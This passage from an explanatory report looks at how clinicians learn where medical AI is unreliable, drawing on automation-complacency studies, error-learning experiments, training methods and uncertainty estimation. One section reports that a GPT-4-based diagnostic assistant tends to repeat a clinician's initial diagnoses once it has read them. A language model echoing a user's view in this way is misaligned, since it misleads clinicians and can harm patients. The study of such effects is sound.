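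The participants kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks by hand. Meanwhile, an automated system monitored four gauges and corrected any that drifted out of range. When it missed a fault, the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key. Each ten-minute block had 16 faults.

| Automation's reliability | Faults it caught per block | Faults left to the person | Share of those the person caught |
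|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 14 | 2 | Low |
| Constant, low | 9 | 7 | Low |
| Alternating every block | 14 or 9 | 2 or 7 | Over 80% after the first 40 minutes |

The automation caught about 72% of faults on average in both the constant and the alternating conditions, so consistency mattered more than overall reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form a fixed view of a system early and stop questioning it if it keeps behaving the same way. Surprisingly, people whose automation missed seven faults per block were no more alert than those whose automation missed two, but with only 24 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

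For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off. People who had worked with constant reliability then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the others. The alternating group stayed vigilant without doing worse on the joystick and fuel tasks.

Parasuraman and colleagues found that people whose only task was watching the gauges caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. The problem therefore arises when people have other tasks, as clinicians nearly always do. Similarly, students working with simulated chemical-plant alarms checked the unreliable ones until a third task took up their time.

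*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. It also finds that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which fits the later finding that physicians with 20 hours of AI training still followed planted errors.

### Surprises in the operating room

In *Adapting to new technology in the operating room*, Cook and Woods (1996) watched anaesthesia staff over 22 operations as they started using a computerised system for monitoring patients during heart surgery. The system combined more functions than the older equipment and automated some of them. They found that it created extra mental and physical work, which tended to fall at the busiest moments.

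Researchers call automation clumsy when it creates the most work at the busiest times. Woods and Sarter explain that when a situation deteriorates, staff need more information and have to communicate more. If they have to work through menus to get that information, this work increases when they have the least time for it.

The anaesthesia staff coped by changing the system's settings and their own routines. Woods and Sarter describe similar workarounds in aviation, where some airlines avoid certain features. This kind of adaptation prevents accidents, so a good safety record doesn't prove that a system is well designed.

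Studies cited by Sarter and Woods found that doctors, like pilots, have gaps in their knowledge of the automated devices they use. One of these studies looked at automatic controllers for intravenous drugs in heart surgery. Suppose a pump reads the number 10 as millilitres an hour in one mode and milligrams an hour in another. A nurse who loses track of the mode could make a mode error, entering the number she intended but giving the wrong dose. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* lists advanced medical systems, along with airliners and military controls, among the places where mode confusion has contributed to accidents and incidents.

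The medical evidence is more limited than the aviation evidence, and 22 operations are too few to show whether the new monitors harmed patients. But the two fields have enough in common that the problem probably isn't unique to pilots.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The comparison works best for the ordinary software that determines when an AI model runs and whether anyone sees the result. This software has modes much like those in a cockpit. In the sepsis systems described earlier, a nurse might see no alert because the patient's risk was low, because an earlier alert had muted later ones, or because the model had labelled the patient "indeterminate". The nurse can't tell which, so the missing alert is as poor a signal as an indicator that vanishes from a pilot's display. Hospitals could fix this fairly easily by displaying the reason.

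The model's own weak spots are harder to deal with. The throttle rule is exact, so a pilot who learns it knows what will happen at 40 knots on every takeoff. In a weak group of patients, errors are only more common. The AI in the first section's worked example was still right in 55% of weak cases, so a clinician who recognised one would know to be careful but not whether that answer was wrong. A display also could not name weak groups that nobody can describe.

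Software updates cause trouble in both aviation and medicine, but the trouble was easier to see in the cockpit. The airline that Sarter and Woods surveyed was using three slightly different versions of the flight software at once. Pilots made 54 reports about entries that the computer rejected, usually because the format for one version didn't work in another. The message "Invalid Entry" didn't help them find the right format, but they knew something was wrong. Clinicians may get no such warning after a change to an AI or to the equipment that feeds it, because the scores arrive in the same format as before. When a software upgrade made a mammography AI recall about four times as many women, the change was visible in the recall figures. An upgrade that made it miss more cancers might go unnoticed until those cancers were found.

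That delay also makes it harder to learn from experience. A pilot whose aircraft flies past its descent point knows within minutes that something is wrong, but a radiologist who accepts a wrong "normal" result may not find out for years, if ever. She can therefore stay mistaken about the AI for longer than a pilot can about the autopilot.

The monitoring experiment applies only partly to clinicians using AI. If clinicians can't tell the AI's strong cases from its weak ones, the AI in the worked example will seem to have a steady accuracy of 91%. That resembles the constant-reliability condition, in which people caught few failures. But anyone who looked at the right gauge in the experiment could see the fault, whereas a radiologist can look at a subtle tumour and still miss it. The experiment also measured general alertness, while calibrated reliance requires people to be more alert in some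 cases than in others.

Perhaps the most useful idea for AI is that automation can mask a growing problem. When ice builds up on a wing, an autopilot can compensate until it reaches its limit, and the crew may take over too late or unprepared. Woods and Sarter point out that a human colleague would have mentioned that the aircraft was getting harder to fly. Similarly, a risk score from a blurred scan can look the same as one from a sharp scan.

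Woods and Sarter recommend displays that show when automation is nearing the limit of what it can handle, with signals that build up gradually. A single alarm at a fixed threshold tends to come too early or too late, and too many warnings would produce the alert fatigue described earlier. An aircraft's designers can measure how close a control is to the end of its range, but a diagnostic model has no such physical limit, so its designers have to estimate how doubtful each answer is, and that estimate can be wrong.

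## How can clinicians learn where an AI is unreliable?

Clinicians can learn where an AI is unreliable if its errors follow a simple pattern and they soon find out when it was wrong. Hospital work seldom meets either condition. In two recent studies, physicians mostly failed to notice that an AI had stopped working or that its labels meant nothing. Teaching can help, but the clearest gain so far was among members of the public, not clinicians, in a task that involved looking for traffic lights in blurry photographs.

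### Mental models of an AI's errors

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) describes a mental model as a simplified picture of the world that someone uses to make predictions. A clinician's mental model of an AI's errors is her idea of which cases it gets wrong. This idea may be as crude as "it struggles with old people".

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people form such models. Online workers played a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether each object on an assembly line was defective. Workers could accept Marvin's answer or press a button that worked out the right one. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and pressing the button earned nothing. The workers could not judge the objects themselves, so they could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong. They got feedback after every choice.

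Learning where an AI is unreliable can be slow even when the pattern is simple. The AI, Marvin, was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and took about 45 rounds to work out that colour didn't matter.

Workers earned less when the pattern had two parts, such as "red squares and small circles". A medical equivalent would be an AI that fails on older patients with high blood pressure and on younger patients with low blood pressure. Workers also generally did worse when the objects had more features, because they had more possible patterns to consider.

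The consistency of Marvin's errors also affected how well workers learned. Workers still improved with practice in versions where Marvin was wrong about 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and never wrong about the others. But when Marvin was also wrong about 15% of the other objects, only around half of the workers made the best choice, and they barely improved. This may be partly because accepting Marvin's answer outside the pattern then earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so workers who never accepted it lost little.

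A medical AI's errors are probably harder to learn to predict than those in any version of the game. In the first section's worked example, the AI is wrong in 45% of weak cases and 5% of common ones. That gap is much smaller than the one between 85% and 15%, which many of the workers failed to learn, and a patient has far more features than a coloured shape.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that developers should sometimes choose a slightly less accurate model if its errors are easier to predict. If nobody can recognise the weak cases of the AI in the worked example, the best a clinician can do is follow it everywhere, which gives 91% accuracy. A second AI is equally good in common cases but right in only 35% of weak ones, so its overall accuracy is 89%. If clinicians can recognise its weak cases and handle them alone with 80% accuracy, the team reaches 93.5%. But if they follow the second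 AI even in those cases, they do worse than with the first.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) makes a similar suggestion after a study with a strategy game. The researchers planted failures in the game's AI, such as one that occurred when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this failure could lure the enemy out of that corner and keep using the AI. Clinicians can sometimes change the conditions that cause a failure too, for example by repeating a blurred scan before running the software.

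An update to an AI can make a clinician's accurate mental model of it wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that new versions should stay compatible with what users have learned to expect. One measure of compatibility is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and the new one in 920, but the new one gets only 870 of the old version's 900 right. The new version is more accurate overall, but it makes 30 new errors in cases where clinicians had good reason to trust the AI.

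### Why the ward is a poor teacher

The workers in the game always found out whether they had chosen correctly. Clinicians often find out late, as with missed cancers, or not at all. For example, a patient who gets worse after a doctor sends her home may go to another hospital.

Treatment can also hide whether the AI was right. If a doctor gives antibiotics after a sepsis alert and the patient recovers, the alert may have caught an infection early or the patient may never have had sepsis. Follow-up scans for blood clots had the same problem. Withholding treatment would show whether the AI was right, but no doctor should do that just to test the software.

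Clinicians also tend to check the AI only when they doubt it, which gives them a skewed sample. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases. A doctor doubts 20 of its answers, including 6 of the 10 wrong ones, and orders another test for each. She finds 6 errors in those 20 cases, so the AI looks 70% accurate to her. The other 4 errors are among the 80 answers she accepted, so she never hears about them. She most needs to learn from these 4 because they looked right to her. She could correct for this by checking a few accepted answers at random, but most of those checks would find nothing wrong.

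In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, some radiologists said that with continued use they had learned which findings the software often got wrong, and that they now rechecked those more carefully. Such learning is plausible for errors that recur and are visible on the image, such as marking a skin fold, but less so for errors the radiologists also missed. The interviews didn't test whether their impressions were accurate.

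### How many cases it takes

Even a clinician who keeps careful records needs a lot of cases. Suppose a vendor claims that an AI is 90% accurate, but in one group of patients it is really 70% accurate. The clinician wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly suspecting an AI that is as good as claimed, and an 80% chance of detecting one that is only 70% accurate. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. The usual approximation for the number of cases is

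n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.9 − 0.7)]² ≈ 19.3

or about 20 cases. The numbers 1.645 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

She would become suspicious if the AI got at least 5 of the 20 cases wrong. An AI with 90% accuracy would get that many wrong by chance about 4% of the time. An AI with 70% accuracy would do so 76% of the time, slightly below the target because the formula is approximate.

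If she sees one such patient a week and always learns the truth, this takes 20 weeks. If she learns it in only one case in four, it takes 80 weeks, and the hospital may well have updated the software by then, in which case she would have to start again.

The time needed depends heavily on how inaccurate the AI is. If it were 55% accurate in this group, as in the weak cases of the worked example, she would need roughly 8 cases. If it were 80% accurate, she would need about 70, which would take more than five years at one known outcome every four weeks. Clinicians can therefore discover a severe weakness alone but will probably miss a moderate one. A hospital that pooled records from 20 doctors could have its first 20 cases in a week or a month.

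This calculation also understates the difficulty, because it assumes that the clinician already knows which group to watch. If she keeps a separate tally for each of ten kinds of patient and the AI is 90% accurate for all of them, she has about a 36% chance of wrongly suspecting that it is unreliable for at least one.

### Noticing that an AI has stopped working

A sudden breakdown should be easier to notice than a weakness in one group of patients. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether people notice a breakdown in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026). They had 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students each classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, helped by what the participants believed was an AI with 96% accuracy. The researchers had edited the AI's answers so that it was right on 9 of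 the first 10 recordings, 6 of the next 10, 5 of the 10 after that and none of the last 10. In the last block, they also took the sound and the picture of the sound wave from different recordings as an extra clue.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every answer from the AI in the last block was wrong, so participants were still following it in 42% of cases. The recordings had not become harder. Half of the participants also answered before seeing the AI's answer, and the accuracy of those unaided answers didn't decline significantly. From the second block onwards, participants did better than the AI but worse than they would have done without it.

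Only 6 of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly whether it had changed, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed a decline.

By the end of the second block, the AI had made 5 errors in 20 recordings, which would be enough to raise suspicion under the rule above. But in the procedure Schlicker and colleagues describe, participants were not told the correct answers, so they could count only how often the AI disagreed with them. They seem to have blamed themselves for some of these disagreements. In the group that answered before seeing the AI's answer, confidence in those unaided answers fell across the blocks even though accuracy held up. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the claim of 96% accuracy led people to doubt their own judgment before they doubted the AI.

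The experiment may make clinicians look worse than they are, because they had no patient to examine and no other test results. But the task may also have been easier than real practice, because the participants had few distractions and a real AI fault would probably be subtler than being wrong every time. The last block combined two faults, so it is unclear which one caused the final drop in accuracy.

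### Learning from outcomes that contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) found in two online experiments that feedback doesn't guarantee that clinicians will learn. Physicians treated 60 imaginary patients, one at a time, for an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, the physicians rated how well the drug worked in each group, from 0 to 100.

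The drug worked equally well for both groups in the first experiment and didn't work at all in the second.

| | Drug that worked | Drug that did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
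| Rated effect in "high sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effect in "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians' own decisions helped make the false labels look true. In the first experiment, they treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients. At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would recover. A physician who remembered only how many patients in each group recovered would conclude that the AI was right. To see the mistake, she would have to compare recovery rates among only the treated patients in each group.

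The same thing can happen with a real risk score. If doctors treat patients with high scores more intensively, the difference in outcomes between high- and low-scoring patients partly reflects the treatment.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been reasonable. Doctors learn to work within established classifications and depart from them only with good reason. The physicians knew nothing about the invented disease, and the instructions didn't say whether anyone had validated the AI, so many probably assumed someone had. But the researchers argue that the physicians' ratings of the drug, at least, should have reflected the recoveries they saw.

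That defence is stronger for the first experiment than for the second. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance could easily produce a 15-point difference in recovery rates, so the evidence against the labels was fairly weak. In the second experiment, about 18 of the 25 or so untreated patients recovered, so a rating of 68 for the drug is hard to justify. In both experiments, the rating for "high sensitivity" patients was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may have based their rating on that figure and ignored the patients who recovered without the drug.

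General attitudes to AI didn't predict how much physicians relied on the labels. In the first experiment, neither a positive view of AI nor a belief that this AI was reliable had a significant effect on which patients they treated.

### Giving an opinion before seeing the AI's

One popular proposal is to make clinicians record their own answer before they see the AI's. They then have to examine the case properly, and any disagreement is obvious. The experiments described earlier gave some reason for optimism, because doctors who answered first mostly stuck to their answers.

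Schlicker and colleagues tested the idea by randomly assigning half of their participants to answer before seeing the AI's answer. This didn't improve accuracy overall. In the final block, where the AI was always wrong, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer straight away. Each group had only 24 people, and an AI that is always wrong is unusual, so this is too little evidence to conclude that answering first does harm. But people clearly can form their own opinion and then abandon it.

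Other researchers have found that order does matter. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that both physicians and laypeople were more likely to defer to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment. The effect on physicians was particularly strong when the AI's explanation came first.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues ran a trial with 70 clinicians, using a version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnosis with the clinician's and pointed out where they disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when they answered first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They scored 75% with conventional resources alone. The AI by itself scored close to 90%, so deferring to it would usually have helped. The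 trial is therefore a poor test of whether answering first protects clinicians from wrong advice.

A clinician who answers first can also bias the AI's answer. In a sample of 58 cases from that trial, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the clinician went first and 3% when the AI did. A language model that has read the clinician's opinion tends to repeat it, so its agreement is weak evidence that the clinician is right. The effect can help or harm patients (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*). Software could avoid the problem by having the model answer from the case notes alone and hiding the result until the clinician has answered.

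Recording a first opinion may still help clinicians learn. Once the outcome is known, a clinician who has recorded both answers can see which was right in the cases where she and the AI disagreed. Schlicker and colleagues add that making independent assessments may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills. However, recording a first opinion takes time, which is a serious objection in a busy clinic.

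### Teaching people where an AI fails

If clinicians learn too slowly from experience, developers can look for the AI's weak spots and teach them to users before they start. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers write short descriptions of how the AI performs on particular kinds of cases. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated much of this work with a four-step method.

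1. People do the task with and without the AI, so that the researchers know how accurate they are and when they tend to rely on it.
2. An algorithm places similar cases close together and searches for regions in which people should rely on the AI more or less than they do.
3. A language model describes each region in words, and the program tests the description by looking for cases it wrongly includes or leaves out. One description began as "the highway during the night with clear, rainy or snowy weather". After two rounds of corrections, it also mentioned that the road was uncongested.
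4. The user tries an example from each region, learns whether she and the AI were right, and then sees the description, accuracy figures and more examples. She repeats the lessons she got wrong.

The researchers tested this on members of the public, who judged whether blurred road photographs contained a traffic light. People were right 78.5% of the time alone, 77.2% with the AI, and 82.6% with the AI after taking the lessons. The AI alone was right 79.0% of the time. All participants, including the untrained ones, had seen a card that gave the AI's accuracy for several kinds of picture, such as 62% for pictures with one to four traffic lights and 90% for those with more than five. The card alone was evidently not enough, so a hospital shouldn't expect much from a table of accuracy figures by patient group.

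A second test used multiple-choice questions and a chatbot, GPT-3.5, and the lessons made no difference. Participants who took them scored 74.4% with the chatbot's help, and a separate group who didn't scored 75.0%. Mozannar and colleagues think this was partly because the chatbot was much better than the participants, who scored 53% alone. Its explanations also sometimes included expressions of uncertainty, so people could already see when to be careful.

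Giving users the descriptions seems to be important. In the group's earlier method, *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), users worked through nine chosen examples and wrote their own rules about when to defer to the AI. Only half of them described the AI's weak regions correctly, and that half performed significantly better than the rest.

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) investigated why the lessons had failed with the chatbot. It used two measures to decide whether a pattern is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of all the AI's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones, among the cases that fit the pattern. The minimum error ratio was 0.5, meaning that at least one in three of those answers was wrong.

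In the first section's worked example, the weak cases have a coverage of 50% (45 of 90 errors) and an error ratio of 0.82 (45 / 55), so they would be well worth teaching. Age in the heart X-ray study is much less promising, because the model was right for 84% of patients over 60, an error ratio of 0.19. A doctor who distrusted every answer about an older patient would question about five right answers for each wrong one. Stringham and colleagues accept that a lower threshold may make sense in medicine, where errors do more harm.

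They found that GPT-3.5 had teachable weak spots, including two health subjects that accounted for 37% of its errors in health. But automatic methods found such patterns inconsistently, and the method Mozannar and colleagues had used did not identify them accurately. There may also be less to teach about better models. On a set of school mathematics problems, five kinds of problem met the threshold for GPT-3.5 and accounted for 38% of its errors, while only one met it for the stronger GPT-4o, accounting for 11% of its errors.

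When Stringham and colleagues taught people the patterns in an AI's failures, they became better at predicting when it would fail, but their accuracy when working with the AI didn't rise. Someone who knows that a chatbot is bad at a certain kind of equation may still be unable to solve it. So warning clinicians that an AI is unreliable for a group of cases is useful only if they can judge those cases better than the AI, or can get a better answer from a test or a colleague.

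### What pathologists wanted to know

*Hello AI* (2019) reports what 21 pathologists wanted from an introduction to an AI for diagnosing prostate cancer, based on interviews before, during and after they used it. As well as the reasons for individual answers, they wanted to know the AI's general strengths and limitations, what its designers had optimised it for, and its "point of view", such as whether it tends to grade cancers severely or leniently. They compared this with what they know about a colleague when they ask for a second opinion.

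*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes how a Google team found it harder than expected to provide this information. Pathologists wanted to know how the AI handled crushed tissue, for example, but the team couldn't calculate the answer because it had never labelled which samples were crushed. Knowledge of the AI's stranger mistakes, such as marking one half of a gland as cancerous and the other half as healthy, was scattered among the engineers.

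The usual accuracy figures didn't help the pathologists decide when to rely on the AI, because they didn't know how accurate they were themselves on the same kinds of case. The team therefore compared the pathologists' accuracy with the AI's. Pathologists tended to grade some of the mildest cancers (grade group 1) as grade group 2, and the AI was better at telling the two apart. So the team advised pathologists who were unsure between the two grades to consider the AI's answer carefully if it was group 1.

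This advice has advantages over a general warning because it starts from something the pathologist can observe, her own uncertainty between two grades, and it also tells her when to rely on the AI more. Most training about AI focuses on when to rely on it less.

Twenty pathologists then used the AI for eight weeks, with a short reminder of the material each week. Nine of the 17 who gave feedback at the end mentioned the advice.

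| | Without the AI | With the AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the advice | 71% | 78% | 7 points |
| Did not mention it | 69% | 72% | 3 points |

This comparison doesn't prove that the advice worked, because the pathologists who remembered it may simply have been more conscientious, and Cai and colleagues made the comparison only after seeing the results. It is more certain that about half of the users didn't bring up the most useful part of their training, despite weekly reminders. Cai and colleagues recommend building reminders into everyday work. For instance, the software could show the advice whenever it assigns grade group 1.

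### Warnings, planted errors and AI courses

A warning is the easiest form of training to provide. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a series of experiments with non-experts on a simulated medical task, warnings made people less likely to adopt the AI's bias. But a general warning doesn't help clinicians tell which answers to doubt. If it makes them more sceptical of everything, they will also reject more correct advice. In the worked example, following the AI in a random half of cases was worse than always following it.

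Practice on planted errors could be more specific. A trainer would give clinicians a series of cases, some with wrong AI answers of the kind the system really makes, and reveal the correct answer after each case. This avoids most of the problems of learning on the ward, because feedback is immediate, treatment can't obscure whether the AI was right, and clinicians learn about the errors they accepted as well as those they caught. Seeing twenty cases from a patient group where the AI is weak would take an afternoon instead of 20 weeks. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice but doesn't test them.

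If half of the practice answers are wrong, clinicians may learn to expect the AI to be wrong half the time. Trainers would need to tell them how common errors really are, or include enough ordinary cases to make this clear. Feedback alone may not be enough, since clinicians in the primary care experiment described earlier learned the correct answer after every case and still accepted half of the wrong recommendations.

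Medical schools are starting to teach students where AI is unreliable. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do and then worked with a chatbot in a custom-built exercise.

A general course on how language models go wrong doesn't show a physician which particular answers are wrong, and evidence from qualified doctors suggests that it doesn't solve the problem. In the 2025 trial in Pakistan, planted errors misled physicians who had all taken such a course. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of them consulted the chatbot, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the average.

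The follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, showed half of its 72 AI-trained physicians how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, along with a rating and a traffic light for its answer to each case. Three other language models supplied the ratings. Planted errors again affected three of the six cases. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. But a figure for overall accuracy doesn't show which answers are wrong, so the traffic light probably accounted for most of the improvement, and physicians could use it without having learned anything about where the AI was weak.

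## How can an AI estimate which of its answers are doubtful?

An AI can estimate how doubtful an answer is from the probabilities it calculates, from disagreement among several models, or from how little a patient resembles its training cases. These estimates usually pick out wrong answers better than chance, but they miss errors a model makes with high confidence. Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. That guarantee is an average over all patients, so the set can miss the right answer more often in groups where the AI is weak.

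Clinicians notice when software doesn't estimate which of its answers are doubtful. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026), a Belgian radiologist says, "The software will never say that it doesn't know."

### Doubt from scarce data and doubt from the case itself

*Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology* (van Daalen, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that classifies tumours of the thymus, a gland in the chest, as low or high risk. The tumours are so rare that the researchers had only 132 patients from 2010 to 2024. Some of the uncertainty in the model's predictions, called epistemic uncertainty, comes from this shortage, and data from more patients would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain however many patients the model was trained on, because scans are noisy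 and outcomes depend partly on chance.

A predicted probability of 50% can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. The model may have learned from thousands of similar patients, half of whom had the disease, or it may have learned from only three. In the first case, a doctor with the same information probably can't do much better, so the useful step is another test. In the second, a doctor who knows the disease well may be more accurate than the model and has good reason to use her own judgment.

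The line between the two isn't sharp. The man in the first section who had stopped his tablets seems unpredictable if a model has only his record, and more records like his wouldn't help. But a doctor can resolve the doubt by asking him whether he is taking them.

### Predicted probabilities and recalibration

Most diagnostic models give each possible diagnosis a probability, and the probability of the top diagnosis is the simplest measure of doubt. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) cites evidence that more elaborate methods don't consistently beat this measure.

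These probabilities are often too high. To recalibrate them, developers run the model on patients with known diagnoses who weren't in the training data. If only 75% of the answers with a probability near 90% are right, the software can display 75% instead. Developers who have too few such patients to correct each level separately usually fit a smooth curve relating the model's probabilities to how often its answers were right.

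Recalibrating with a rising curve changes the probabilities but not their order, so a wrong answer that had a higher probability than a right one still will afterwards. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the extreme example of a model that attaches its overall accuracy to every answer. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its right and wrong answers get the same score. The AI in the first section's worked example would do this if it reported 91% for everyone. If it instead reported 95% in common cases and 55% in weak ones, it would also be well calibrated, and clinicians could see where to be careful.

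Researchers measure this ability to separate right from wrong answers with a version of AUROC, which is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. Reporting 91% for everyone gives 0.5. Reporting 95% in common cases and 55% in the rest gives only 0.72 because half of the AI's errors are in common cases. An AUROC of about 0.7 can therefore be useful even though many errors still carry high confidence.

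A score can also rank errors well but be poorly calibrated. On questions about medical images, *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) found that the score that ranked errors best was among the worst calibrated for several models.

### Disagreement among several models

Developers can train an ensemble of several models on the same data from different random starting points. The models tend to learn the same thing where training cases are plentiful, but extrapolate in different directions where cases are scarce. If five models all give a patient a 50% risk, the doubt is probably inherent in the case. If they give 5%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 95%, the average is still 50%, but the training data evidently weren't enough to determine the patient's risk.

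Monte Carlo dropout, a method that needs less computation, uses one model and randomly switches off parts of it each time it runs. According to Borden, Graham‐Knight and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification of U‐Net based segmentation tool using conformal prediction*, it takes 10 to 50 runs per case, which becomes a lot of computation when a patient has hundreds of CT slices.

Both methods miss errors that the models share. If all five models have learned the chest-drain shortcut described earlier, they will agree that a patient with an untreated collapsed lung is healthy.

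### Patients unlike the training data

Another way to find doubtful answers is to check whether the training data included similar patients. The thymus model uses two measurements, the tumour's roundness and its brightness on the scan, so each patient can be plotted as a point on a graph. A new patient whose point is far from all the training points is unlike the patients in the training data. COMPOSER labels sepsis patients "indeterminate" based on a similar comparison.

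How a distance score is calculated affects which patients it accepts. The score van Daalen and colleagues used also depends on which risk group is nearer. In one of their illustrations, it accepted a patient who was far from everyone because he was still clearly closer to the high-risk group than to the low-risk one.

*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) describes a different test of familiarity. The software compresses a patient's data into a few numbers, then tries to rebuild the original from them. A poor reconstruction suggests that the patient is unlike the training cases. The software also gives more weight to the features that matter most to the prediction, and shows how much each one adds to the doubt. For a 71-year-old man whom the model wrongly classed as having lung cancer, the entry "Smoker: yes" added most to the doubt.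 An oncologist commented that this entry wasn't enough and that one would need to know how much he smoked. Showing the source of the doubt is more useful than a bare warning because the doctor can see what to ask.

But the method was only slightly better at finding errors. On the lung cancer data its AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.81 for a simple measure of how spread out one model's probabilities were, and the margins of error overlapped. Ensembles did worse on these data, and their results varied widely.

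A model can still be right about a patient unlike those in its training data. For example, an X-ray with a new style of left-right marker is unusual in a way that may not matter. A model can also perform poorly on a group that is well represented in its training data, and patients in that group won't look unfamiliar.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible diagnoses. Suppose a hospital wants the set to contain the true diagnosis for 90% of patients. The hospital has 99 past patients with confirmed diagnoses, none of them in the training data.

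1. Give each past patient an error score, which is one minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. If the model gave 70% to heart failure and the patient had it, the score is 0.3.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest, since (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose it is 0.8.
3. For a new patient, keep every diagnosis that would have a score of 0.8 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.2.

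| Diagnosis | Probability | Score if true | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Heart failure | 0.30 | 0.70 | Yes |
| COPD (chronic lung disease) | 0.10 | 0.90 | No |
| Other | 0.05 | 0.95 | No |

The clinician would see "pneumonia or heart failure".

The method works because the new patient comes from the same population as the others. If we ranked all 100 scores, hers would be equally likely to land in any of the 100 places, so there is a 90% chance that it is among the 90 lowest. If it is, the set includes her true diagnosis. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, though a poor model will produce larger sets.

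The 90% is also an average over the groups of 99 patients the hospital might have used. With any one group, the true coverage (the share of future patients whose set contains the right diagnosis) would usually be between 83% and 95%. A larger group would narrow that range.

A set with one diagnosis suggests less doubt than a set with four, but Mehrtens and colleagues warn against treating every one-diagnosis set as 90% reliable, because the guarantee applies to all the sets together. They give the example of a test with two possible answers, such as benign or malignant. The method could reach 90% coverage by giving the right answer alone for 80% of patients, both answers for 10% and the wrong answer alone for 10%. It could also reach 90% by giving both answers for 90% of patients and the wrong answer alone for the other 10%, in which case every one-diagnosis set would be wrong.

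Conformal prediction can also mark doubtful parts of an image. Borden and colleagues applied it to software that outlines the heart and lungs on CT scans before radiotherapy. They raised the coverage target and measured how quickly the number of certain pixels in each outline fell. It fell faster in outlines of hearts that clinicians hadn't drawn. A cutoff based on this speed would have removed 136 of these 237 outlines, but also 94 of the 944 outlines of hearts that clinicians had drawn. Clinicians' habits in outlining the heart had changed over the years, so some of the 237 may have been real hearts that nobody had needed to mark.

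### Why 90% overall can mean 72% for some patients

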